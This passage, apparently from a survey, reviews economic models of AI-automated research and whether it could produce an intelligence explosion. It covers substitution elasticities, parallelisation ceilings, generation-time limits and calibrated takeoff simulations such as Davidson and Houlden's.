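This apparently wide margin depends on little data. Only 15 of the tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Fitting the curve to all tasks over one hour instead lowers the returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, the lowest value Tadepalli considers, has nearly the same effect, and the two changes together lower the returns to about 0.5. The central value of σ comes from a model of the whole economy. As Tadepalli acknowledges, no one has estimated how well AI labour substitutes for human researchers across research tasks.

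To allow for this uncertainty, Tadepalli draws the inputs 200,000 times from ranges that span the published estimates. In 95% of draws, the efficiency returns lie between 0.45 and 2.52, while the capability returns range more widely, from 0.60 up to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Only the efficiency condition fails in 37%, only the capability condition fails in 7%, and both fail in the remaining 7%.

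The 49% depends on the chosen ranges, so it is not the probability of an explosion, as Tadepalli stresses. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and the growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

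The model includes only the human bottleneck. It uses computing power only to run AI researchers, so experiments and training runs never slow them down. Adding experiments could easily reverse the central result. With a labour weight of 0.5 and no gain in the efficiency of experiments, efficiency returns of 1.07 would fall to about 0.54. The model also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as just a more efficient worker on that task, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. And because people always keep some tasks, the model can't describe what happens after full automation.

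### Weak links and the speed of automation

Growth economists apply the same task model to whole economies, and their forecasts are much more sedate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs. Output would rise by a factor of:

(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is close to the human-bottleneck bound, but the exponent is lower by 1 because the calculation doesn't move displaced workers to the remaining tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in half of all human work, which is a third of the economy, would raise output by a little under a fifth. At a σ of 0.75, that same change would more than triple output, so the small gains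 depend on σ being low.

Data on computers give some support for a low elasticity of substitution. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet computers' share of national income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. Jones and Tonetti argue that this share should have risen if computing could easily replace other inputs.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same reasoning to research. (He wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, the author of the 1995 growth equation.) In this version, a laboratory with a fixed budget divides its spending between people and machines, and ρ is −1, so σ is 0.5. Machines of all kinds start with a third of the budget. The effect of infinitely good machines then depends on which tasks they can do:

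| What becomes infinitely productive | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines do now | 1.44 times |
| All of the tasks that machines do now | 2.25 times |
| Those, and 25% of the tasks that people do | 4 times |
| Those, and 90% of the tasks that people do | 225 times |

AI cannot speed up research tenfold until it takes over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at the tasks it does. The evidence for a ρ near −1 comes partly from studies of research teams and partly from experience. For example, a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced correspondingly faster. Benjamin Jones expects large differences between fields, however. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is thinking, superintelligent AI could make progress many times faster. AI research involves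 a lot of software design, but also a lot of experiments.

Weak links may not prevent an explosion, since AI may keep removing them. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth only reaches about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) summarises the later simulations as showing that growth could explode, but slowly.

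Critics accept most of this argument but doubt that the change would be slow. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a different talk by Charles Jones, argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, so the forecast depends on when that happens. It expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model help with all tasks indiscriminately, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough would be most profitable. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to propose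 than to build. Chan and colleagues also think that fast enough automation could outpace the bottlenecks, citing simulations by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

The two sides can be compared by how fast the human-only share shrinks, because the human-bottleneck bound grows at that rate divided by 1 − σ. Jones and Tonetti put the rate at about 1.7% a year for American private business since 1950, and about 4% for the computer industry. Tadepalli's central figures imply that the human share of AI research shrinks by almost 70% a year through better software alone. This difference in rates matters more than any plausible disagreement about σ.

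Neither figure is well supported. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT judge which tasks each industry had automated by each decade, a step they call heroic. Tadepalli's figure relies on test tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, which are easier to automate than deciding what to study next. It also assumes that each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work, including the last tasks, which proponents of the weak-link view doubt.

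But even a permanent weak link can allow a very large speed-up. Suppose AI never learns to do 5% of AI research. There is then no singularity, because effort can't rise above a fixed multiple of L. With σ at 0.61, that multiple is about 2,200, and with a λ of 0.6 the pace of progress could still rise about 100-fold. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the pace could rise 13-fold.

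## Research steps that cannot be done at the same time

Even if AI could do every research task and chips were plentiful, some steps would still have to wait for others to finish. For example, nobody can analyse an experiment before running it. The research production function accounts for this only through the parallelisation exponent, λ, which is a constant. As long as λ is above zero, the function implies that a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast today.

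Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds a constant λ implausible. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. But if λ were constant at 0.6 and 100 engineers could double the factory's productivity in a year, about 7 billion engineers could do it in ten minutes.

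A company that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, because it can build a second factory identical to the first. In research, a second copy of the same blueprint adds almost nothing, so extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

### A ceiling on useful effort

Trammell gives the means of doing this a name, "parallelization technology", and treats it as a separate input to research. A simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the factory at once would be one example. Another is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets a single project make use of more computing power. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw research input or the technology for using it in parallel. In the notation of the software model, a simple version of this rule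 is:

R = min(C·A, P)

C·A is the supply of AI labour, as before, and P is the most labour that current methods can absorb. When C·A is below P, the model is unchanged. Above P, extra researchers add nothing, whereas with a constant λ they always add something.

P can rise, because it is not a physical limit. Better robots and simulators might one day let engineers rebuild the whole factory very quickly. The outcome depends on how fast P rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P grows at least as fast as the supply of research labour, the standard result holds and there is no delay. If it grows more slowly than research labour but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep rising.

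Suppose each 1% rise in A raises P by θ%. It also raises the supply of labour by 1%, because the number of chips is fixed. Once labour has reached the ceiling, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(θλ−β), so it keeps rising only if θ is above β/λ, which is 1/r. In this version, growing faster than the frontier means θ is above 1/r. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so r is 1.5 and the threshold for θ is two-thirds. The first doubling after labour reaches the ceiling takes three months.

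| θ | Rise in P when software doubles | Doubling times in months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3, 2.6, 2.3, 2.0, … | Singularity after about 23 months |
| 0.8 | 74% | 3, 2.8, 2.7, 2.5, … | Singularity after about 56 months |
| 0.67 | 59% | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 41% | 3, 3.2, 3.4, 3.7, … | Growth slows down |

The ceiling can only make an explosion less likely. If r is below 1, growth fades with or without it. If r is above 1, past growth rates are no longer enough to tell whether an explosion would occur, because θ can't be inferred from them. Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the tighter limit. If so, almost all the historical data come from times when the ceiling had no effect, which makes the argument hard to support or refute with those data.

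The starting gap between P and the supply of labour matters as much as θ. If a company's methods could absorb 100 times the labour it had just after full automation, the ceiling would have no effect until software had improved 10,000-fold with a θ of 0.5, or 10-billion-fold with a θ of 0.8. In the second case, some other limit would probably have ended the explosion by then. But automation could multiply a company's research workforce about 10,000-fold, from a few thousand employees to the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If the company's methods could absorb only 100 times its present workforce, the ceiling would apply from the first day. With a λ of 0.6, progress would then speed up about 16-fold, compared with 250-fold without the ceiling.

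### Why the ceiling is finite

Even with a vast number of chips, a company could not avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Trammell illustrates this with a model that has ten trillion parameters, each assumed to be a single bit. The model has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better when they have seen the results of earlier ones.

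Experiments also take time to run. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each one. If each experiment takes two weeks and its design depends on the previous result, a laboratory can complete 26 in a year, whether it has a hundred AI researchers or a million.

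The need to coordinate is the other source of the ceiling. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results, and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions. Someone also has to fit their results together. Finding better ways to coordinate is itself a research problem, subject to the same limits.

AI teams may be much easier to coordinate than human ones. A new copy can start with the same trained weights and background information as its colleagues, and it can read their code and experiment logs, whereas a human recruit needs years of education and then time to settle in. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But there would still be a limit, and a workforce that keeps growing fast enough will reach it.

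Identical weights make AI researchers easy to coordinate, but also more likely to duplicate each other's work, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. At present the copies are less varied than a human team, but AI developers may eventually make their systems more varied than any human team, since neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

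Some gains from automation don't depend on the number of researchers, so the ceiling limits them less. Each AI researcher could become more intelligent or develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to found competitors, and some growth models suggest that this would help technology a great deal. Trammell mentions both possibilities and does not conclude that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. The argument for a ceiling is strongest against models in which automation helps mainly by supplying more workers, as in most models so far.

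Nobody knows what θ is, but an experiment could help measure it. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT faster to train, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Fixing the time helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of sustained research, two effects that are mixed together in historical data. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much investment in such tools can raise that size.

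The technical paper behind the argument, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests looking at the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If each works well without the others, different teams could have found them at the same time. If many work only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order. This test would cost less than running thousands of agents, but a small model that trains in minutes may be a poor guide to research on models that take months to train.

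### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

Even if a million AI researchers could work together perfectly, their improvements would take time to feed back into research. A company has to design a better model, train it and deploy it before that model can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. The growth equation has no such delay, so every improvement in it speeds up research immediately.

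Ord compares the loop to the squeal of a microphone placed too near its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Engineers can ignore such short steps for most purposes, but a step in AI research can last for months.

Explosive growth depends heavily on whether improvements take effect continuously or in steps. If A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting from 1 and with time measured in rounds, it becomes infinite after exactly one round. If improvements instead take effect only at the end of each round, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after every round. It could become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds took place before then, which would require their length to shrink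 towards zero.

Generation times also have to shrink fast enough. Ord proves that growth in rounds has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A rises above every finite level as the rounds continue forever. The table illustrates the first condition with two sequences that both begin with a 12-month round. In one, each round takes half as long as the round before (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on). In the other, round n takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on).

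| Rounds completed | Months taken if rounds halve | Months taken if round n takes 12/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | Just under 24 | 35 |
| 100 | Just under 24 | 62 |
| 1,000 | Just under 24 | 90 |
| Infinitely many | 24 | Never completed |

In the slower sequence, the rounds still become extremely short, with the thousandth taking less than nine hours. But their total duration grows without limit, so only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date.

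Large gains in each round can't produce a singularity if the rounds shrink too slowly. With the slower sequence, there is no singularity even if A grows by a larger and larger factor every time. The halving sequence leads to a singularity after 24 months, even if each round adds only one unit to A.

Solomonoff's example from 1985, in which the doublings of chip speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, meets both conditions. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the chips don't have to improve exponentially. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and the chips in round n are n² times as fast as the first ones. The first four rounds then take 12, 3, 1.3 and 0.75 months, and infinitely many rounds fit into less than 20 months. If the chips are only n times as fast, the rounds follow the slower sequence in the table and there is no singularity. Ord considers both scenarios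 impractical, because each generation of chips has needed more labour and capital than the last and a new generation takes time to manufacture.

Falling doubling times therefore do not show that a singularity is approaching. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, ..., the doubling time shrinks towards zero even though every round takes the same amount of time. Ord's example is a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, the capability would still be finite at every later date.

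Economists' models often don't separate self-sustaining acceleration from a singularity. In Tadepalli's model, as in the standard equation, the first always leads to the second. Cunningham and colleagues define the two separately and use "intelligence explosion" only when capabilities become infinite in finite time. They also allow λ and β to change as software improves, so an acceleration that is self-sustaining today may not remain so.

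One could object that some of the many feedback loops in AI research are very short. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the program that gives it instructions and tools, in seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord replies that the short loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that kept rewriting its scaffold without changing the underlying model would soon run out of useful changes.

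This argument is strong against infinite growth but less useful for predicting the next few years. In the first row of the earlier table, where the ceiling causes no delay, the doubling time falls from three months to one month after eight doublings, in about month 15. If no round can be shorter than a month, the continuous equation should be badly wrong from about then on, and delays would slow progress somewhat before that. But software would by then have improved by a factor of up to 256. Accounting for the rounds removes the singularity in month 23 but does not rule out most of this earlier growth.

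*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calculates how much a fixed delay limits the feedback. Its model has a reproduction number, like the one used for infections, which compares how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the remaining research. If the number is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from round to round. Their growth rate cannot exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay, however much research effort a company adds. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the effects can at most double every six months. Burtsev cites Trammell's ceiling as something that could slow research before the delay does.

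### From acceleration to saturation

If the generation time has a floor, an explosion passes through several phases, according to Ord, who assumes that each round improves AI by the same percentage. At first people do the research, and progress is exponential at human speed. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, the growth rate stops climbing, and progress is exponential again but at machine speed. Finally AI approaches some upper limit and growth levels off, so the whole path looks like an S-shaped curve with an unusually steep middle.

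Suppose that each round in the halving sequence doubles the software and that no round can take less than a month. The first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, for a total of 22.5 months. If rounds could keep getting shorter, software would become infinite six weeks later. With the one-month minimum, it instead doubles every month and improves 4,096-fold over the following year, unless it reaches its upper limit first.

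That upper limit could be well below the most intelligent system that physics allows. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best performance possible on silicon chips, the best possible with neural networks, and the lack of training data on things people rarely write down. An explosion might also stall because of a weakness in the AI that started it, so two explosions could end at quite different levels.

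Growth could also come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that AI is good at improving one part of model training but not another, so progress speeds up until the other part accounts for nearly all the cost. Some parts are also close to their limits. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, research can at most double its efficiency. In Burtsev's model, too, the reproduction number falls below 1 as a research paradigm runs out of improvements, but a breakthrough can raise it again and start another burst.

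Some measures of AI could become infinite. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite if the system reaches 100% reliability. METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite horizon would mean that AI could complete tasks like those in METR's tests with perfect reliability, whatever the tasks' length. The same system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job, so a singularity in a forecast of time horizons would be much less dramatic than it sounds.

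### What survives both limits

Trammell's ceiling limits how much labour a company can use at one moment, while Ord's generation time limits how often its gains can compound. A better method for coordinating a million agents would raise the ceiling but would not make the next training run finish sooner. A company could also cut its training runs to a day and still be unable to coordinate more than a thousand agents. Faster chips would ease both limits, which overlap because a long serial experiment restricts what extra researchers can do today and delays the improvements that come from it.

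Ord's argument rules out a singularity more firmly than Trammell's model, in which one can still happen if the ceiling rises quickly enough. Ord's argument requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, however fast the ceiling rises, and that looks physically impossible for any loop that includes training a model.

Very fast finite growth is possible even if both arguments are right. Suppose that a company's useful research effort jumps to 100 times its present level and then never rises again. This assumption is more pessimistic than any of Trammell's three cases, and it doesn't rely on gains compounding from one round to the next. Suppose also that software efficiency is tripling every year before the jump, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, software would improve about 180-fold in the first year, 5-fold in the second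 and 2.6-fold in the third. Growth in the third year would be slower than before automation, but by the end of that year software would be over 2,000 times as efficient as before the jump. The first year's gain would probably take longer than a year, because experiments take time.

The feedback can also be powerful when the rounds don't get shorter. Burtsev simulates several paths with a fixed delay of six months. With no feedback, AI takes 72 years to get from broad competence to a much higher level that Burtsev calls superintelligence. With the strongest feedback, it takes less than six months. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different patterns, so the simulation is not evidence that the fastest path is likely. It does show that the transition can be extremely abrupt even though a fixed delay makes a singularity impossible.

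A one-time increase in research speed could be dangerous even if progress did not keep accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the curve of progress otherwise kept its shape, companies would make a decade of progress every year. Safety researchers and governments would have about five weeks to respond to progress that now takes a year.

Both limits invalidate forecasts of when a singularity will happen, because those dates depend on what the equation predicts after growth has become enormous, which is where the limits matter most. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out a singularity, because the result depends on the whole later path. Measurements could still show how close a company is to either limit, and Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report how long their training cycles take. If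 those cycles stopped getting shorter while the number of AI researchers kept growing, further acceleration would have to come from larger gains in each cycle.

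## What calibrated simulations predict

To forecast with the growth equation, modellers choose values for λ, β and the other constants, then simulate the path on a computer. The program calculates how fast software improves at its present level, moves forward a short time step and repeats. The procedure doesn't check the constants, so a simulation with the wrong λ produces a curve that looks as convincing as one with the right λ.

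A model's good fit to past data gives little assurance that its forecasts are right. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a month before that date, that world population was still finite.

Because nobody knows the constants, modellers usually draw them at random from plausible ranges, run the simulation thousands of times and count how often each outcome occurs. Tadepalli's 49% figure comes from this method.

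### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), produced an influential early simulation. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Tasks are weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and "readily" means that companies could profitably put AI to work on a task within about a year.

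Davidson's best guess was that training the second system would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. The model simulates how long the largest training run takes to grow by that factor while AI does more and more of the research. The summary on Coefficient Giving's website gives a median of three years. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years when the inputs are drawn at random, with full automation in 2045, a date now mainly of historical interest.

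A three-year takeoff need not involve much acceleration. Davidson and Houlden later estimated that effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years without any acceleration, so the short takeoff depends heavily on the size of the gap Davidson assumed between the two levels.

λ appears in the model as the "parallelization penalty", a confusing name because a higher value means a smaller loss. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by about five years in the *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, and by two to three years in runs by a reader of the review. These delays are small given that, at a λ of 0.1, ten times as many researchers speed up progress by only about a quarter. But companies in the model also spend more on chips each year, which raises effective compute whatever λ is.

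Other inputs can matter more than λ. With λ held at 0.7, Kannegieter reports full automation in 2027 under aggressive settings and in 2040 under best-guess settings. All these runs give the date of full automation rather than the length of the takeoff. A lower λ should also lengthen the takeoff, because the AI labour added during it would speed up research less.

The results also depend on σ, which determines how well AI labour can make up for missing human labour. The human-bottleneck bound from the task model gives a rough idea of how much σ matters. If λ is 0.7, AI labour is abundant and AI can do half of all research tasks, progress could be up to 4.3 times as fast with a σ of 0.67, but only up to twice as fast with a σ of 0.3. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limits are 126 times and 10 times. A lower σ therefore makes the takeoff longer and concentrates the acceleration near its end.

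Physical capital also limits output. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the capital stock and technology stay fixed. In a constant-elasticity function with equal weights, a fourfold cap corresponds to a ρ of −0.5, or a σ of 0.67. AI could therefore become far more capable without much immediate effect on GDP, which is why Davidson measures takeoff mainly by the tasks AI can do.

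Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* made the simulation public so anyone could change the inputs. Its main weakness for this question is that it covers the approach to full automation but little of what follows.

### A ceiling turns the hyperbola into an S-curve

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model starts where the earlier one stops, when AI has just taken over all research at one company. It holds the number of chips fixed and estimates only how far and how fast software improves. The elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute is 1, so research effort has no cap.

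The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. At each step it does two calculations:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(α·λ·(1/(α·r) − 1))

next α·r = last α·r − (starting α·r) / N

N is the number of doublings between the starting point and the ceiling, which is the best software possible on those chips. The first line is the growth equation with the labour weight included, so doublings get shorter while α·r is above 1 and longer once it is below 1. The added second line lowers α·r by the same amount after every doubling, until α·r reaches zero at the ceiling. With α and λ fixed, β therefore rises, slowly at first and then without limit.

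The simulation draws four inputs from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| α·r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| α·λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Factors of ten to the ceiling | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The middle value of 1.2 comes from records of past software progress and already allows for the scarcity of computing power, so multiplying it by the labour weight α would count that scarcity twice. The range for α·λ centres on a λ of 0.6 and an α of 0.5. With α at 0.5, the upper end of the range would require a λ of 1.2, so it makes sense only if the labour weight is higher than the central case assumes.

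Davidson and Houlden set the initial speed-up at 8, partly by judgement. Interviews with AI researchers implied values between 10 and 28, and the growth equation gives about 15 for the workforce the model assumes. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower value because weaker AI will probably have made many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives.

The limit on how efficient AI training can become is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate research takes about 10^28 calculations, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Training could then become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and they widen this to a range of 100 to 1 million times.

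AI training could also become more efficient than human learning. By the standards of language models, a brain sees far too little data for its size, and people spend much of their lives on things that have nothing to do with AI research. The brain is also made of cells that can communicate only slowly. The two researchers estimated that overcoming such handicaps could add another 4 to 14 factors of ten, but cut the range to between 4 and 10 because they might have counted some gains twice. The total is a very large extrapolation, since the biggest gain they found on record was a 100-fold improvement in training efficiency over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

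### The recursion by hand

With the middle values, an eightfold speed-up cuts the time software takes to double from three months to 11.4 days for the first doubling. The exponent in the first line is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05. Since 2^−0.05 is 0.966, the second doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the first, or 11.0 days.

At the recent pace, the ceiling is 11 years of AI progress away. Effective compute has doubled about four times a year, and Davidson and Houlden estimate that each doubling of training efficiency corresponds to about two doublings of software in the model's units, so N, the number of doublings to the ceiling, is 88. (The paper mentions only the four doublings a year. Using that figure alone would make N 44, but it would also put the most distant ceiling only 64 doublings away, and the paper reports runs with at least 80.) After one doubling, α·r falls from 1.2 to 1.186,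 so the third doubling takes 10.7 days.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | α·r | Next doubling, in days | Next doubling with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.19 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.17 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| 15 | 4.7 | 1.00 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| 24 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| 35 | 11.7 | 0.72 | 17 | 3.4 |
| 46 | 22.3 | 0.57 | 58 | 2.3 |

Without the ceiling, simulated software becomes infinite after 11 months. With it, progress speeds up for 15 doublings and then slows. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year and 11 times in the second, which is still nearly three times the pace before automation.

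Davidson and Houlden report results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, and they attribute half of that progress to software and half to more computing power. One year of overall progress therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The first year of the central case produces a little over four years of overall progress.

### How much progress fits into a year

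Across all the random draws, the chance of a very fast year is as follows:

| Overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the figures for one year to 60% and 20%, and ask readers to take at most one digit seriously. They are more confident that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast. Thirty times as fast would require a new paradigm.

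The parallelisation exponent matters little. In the central case, three years of progress take 7.3 months. This rises to 8.1 months if α·λ is halved and falls to 6.0 months if α·λ is doubled. The initial speed-up matters far more. The same progress takes 29 months with an initial speed-up of 2, but less than two months with an initial speed-up of 32.

The simulation understates how much λ matters because it draws the initial speed-up separately from λ, although a lower λ should also reduce the speed-up. Some runs can therefore combine a very low λ with a 32-fold initial speed-up, which is hard to justify.

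The steady decline of α·r is also a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. If α·r instead stayed at 1.2 until software hit the ceiling, the central case would produce all 11 years of progress in ten and a half months, rather than four years of progress in the first year. The evidence for a gradual decline is no better than the evidence for the height of the ceiling.

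Two variants of the model do not change the general conclusion. The first accounts for the time it takes to train new models. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training runs have to become half as long, so the company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten them. This hardly changes the results, but it assumes that training runs can become as short as necessary, and Ord argues that they cannot. In the central case most doublings take less than two weeks, so either training must become very quick or most of the gains must come from improvements that need no new training run.

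In the second variant, AI speeds up research gradually before automating it fully. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because the variant also uses a higher α·r, with a middle value of 1.7, and a more distant ceiling.

Both variants keep σ at 1. In the earlier calculation with a ρ of −0.2, growth began to slow after two or three doublings, compared with 15 doublings here.

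### Other ways to model the bottlenecks

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, relies less on estimates of r. It estimates how long human researchers would take to build superhuman AI alone, then adjusts for AI speeding up the work. It forecasts about eight months between an AI that codes better than any human and a superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden very roughly equate this to six years of progress, and their own model gives about a 20% chance of anything faster.

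The same group later built a full simulation, the AI Futures Model. It applies the parallelisation penalty to coding, combines coding with experimental compute in a constant-elasticity function, and multiplies the result by "research taste", the skill of choosing informative experiments. A laboratory whose coders are all waiting for chips can therefore still speed up if its AI gets better at deciding which experiments to run. Davidson and Houlden's model instead counts better judgement as more labour.

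In Epoch AI's GATE model, which covers the whole economy, the main bottleneck is that economic tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the tasks AI cannot yet do limit output. Companies pay for research on chips and software out of that output, so AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer. The model leaves out most of the direct loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.

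### Several loops at once

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. They add the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. The condition for explosive growth applies to all the loops together, so a company's software might improve too slowly to sustain an explosion by itself but still be part of a larger loop that does.

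A simplified case with two sectors, software and chips, shows how the loops add up. The supply of AI researchers grows when either improves. Suppose AI does all software research and a fraction f of chip research, with a σ of 1. For growth to be steady, software has to grow r_software times as fast as the supply of AI researchers, and chips f·r_chips times as fast. The supply grows as fast as the two combined, so growth is explosive if:

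r_software + f·r_chips > 1

If r_software is 0.8, software research alone fizzles out. Trammell and Korinek's estimate of r for semiconductors is about 5, so automating 5% of chip research adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.05, above the threshold of 1. Automating a small share of research can therefore matter a great deal in a field where research has high returns.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. The 5% probably matters for a reason similar to that in the two-sector case, although their model is more general.

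Bottlenecks weaken this result considerably if the automated share stays at 5%. With a σ of 0.5, unlimited AI labour on 5% of chip research tasks raises research effort by at most 11%. Once effort is near that limit, better software no longer speeds up chip research, and the second term in the condition shrinks to zero. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find, however, that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI automates more tasks fast enough.

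Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, gives rough odds for three feedback loops. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. The odds are about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, not simulation results. The loops with better odds are also slower, because new chips and factories take years to develop and build.

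### A spread of dates

Each of these simulations gives a single path once its constants are fixed. Real research is less regular, because a laboratory may wait months for an important idea or find two in a week. Li and colleagues add this randomness to the growth equation. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, at an average rate proportional to A^(λ−β), and each multiplies A by a fixed factor.

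Luck doesn't change the threshold at r = 1, but it makes the date of the singularity uncertain. How uncertain depends on whether progress comes from many small ideas or a few big ones. The following results use Chan and colleagues' central estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), with software initially doubling about every 4.5 months.

| Gain from each improvement | Average months to singularity | 5% to 95% range | Chance within a year |
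|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

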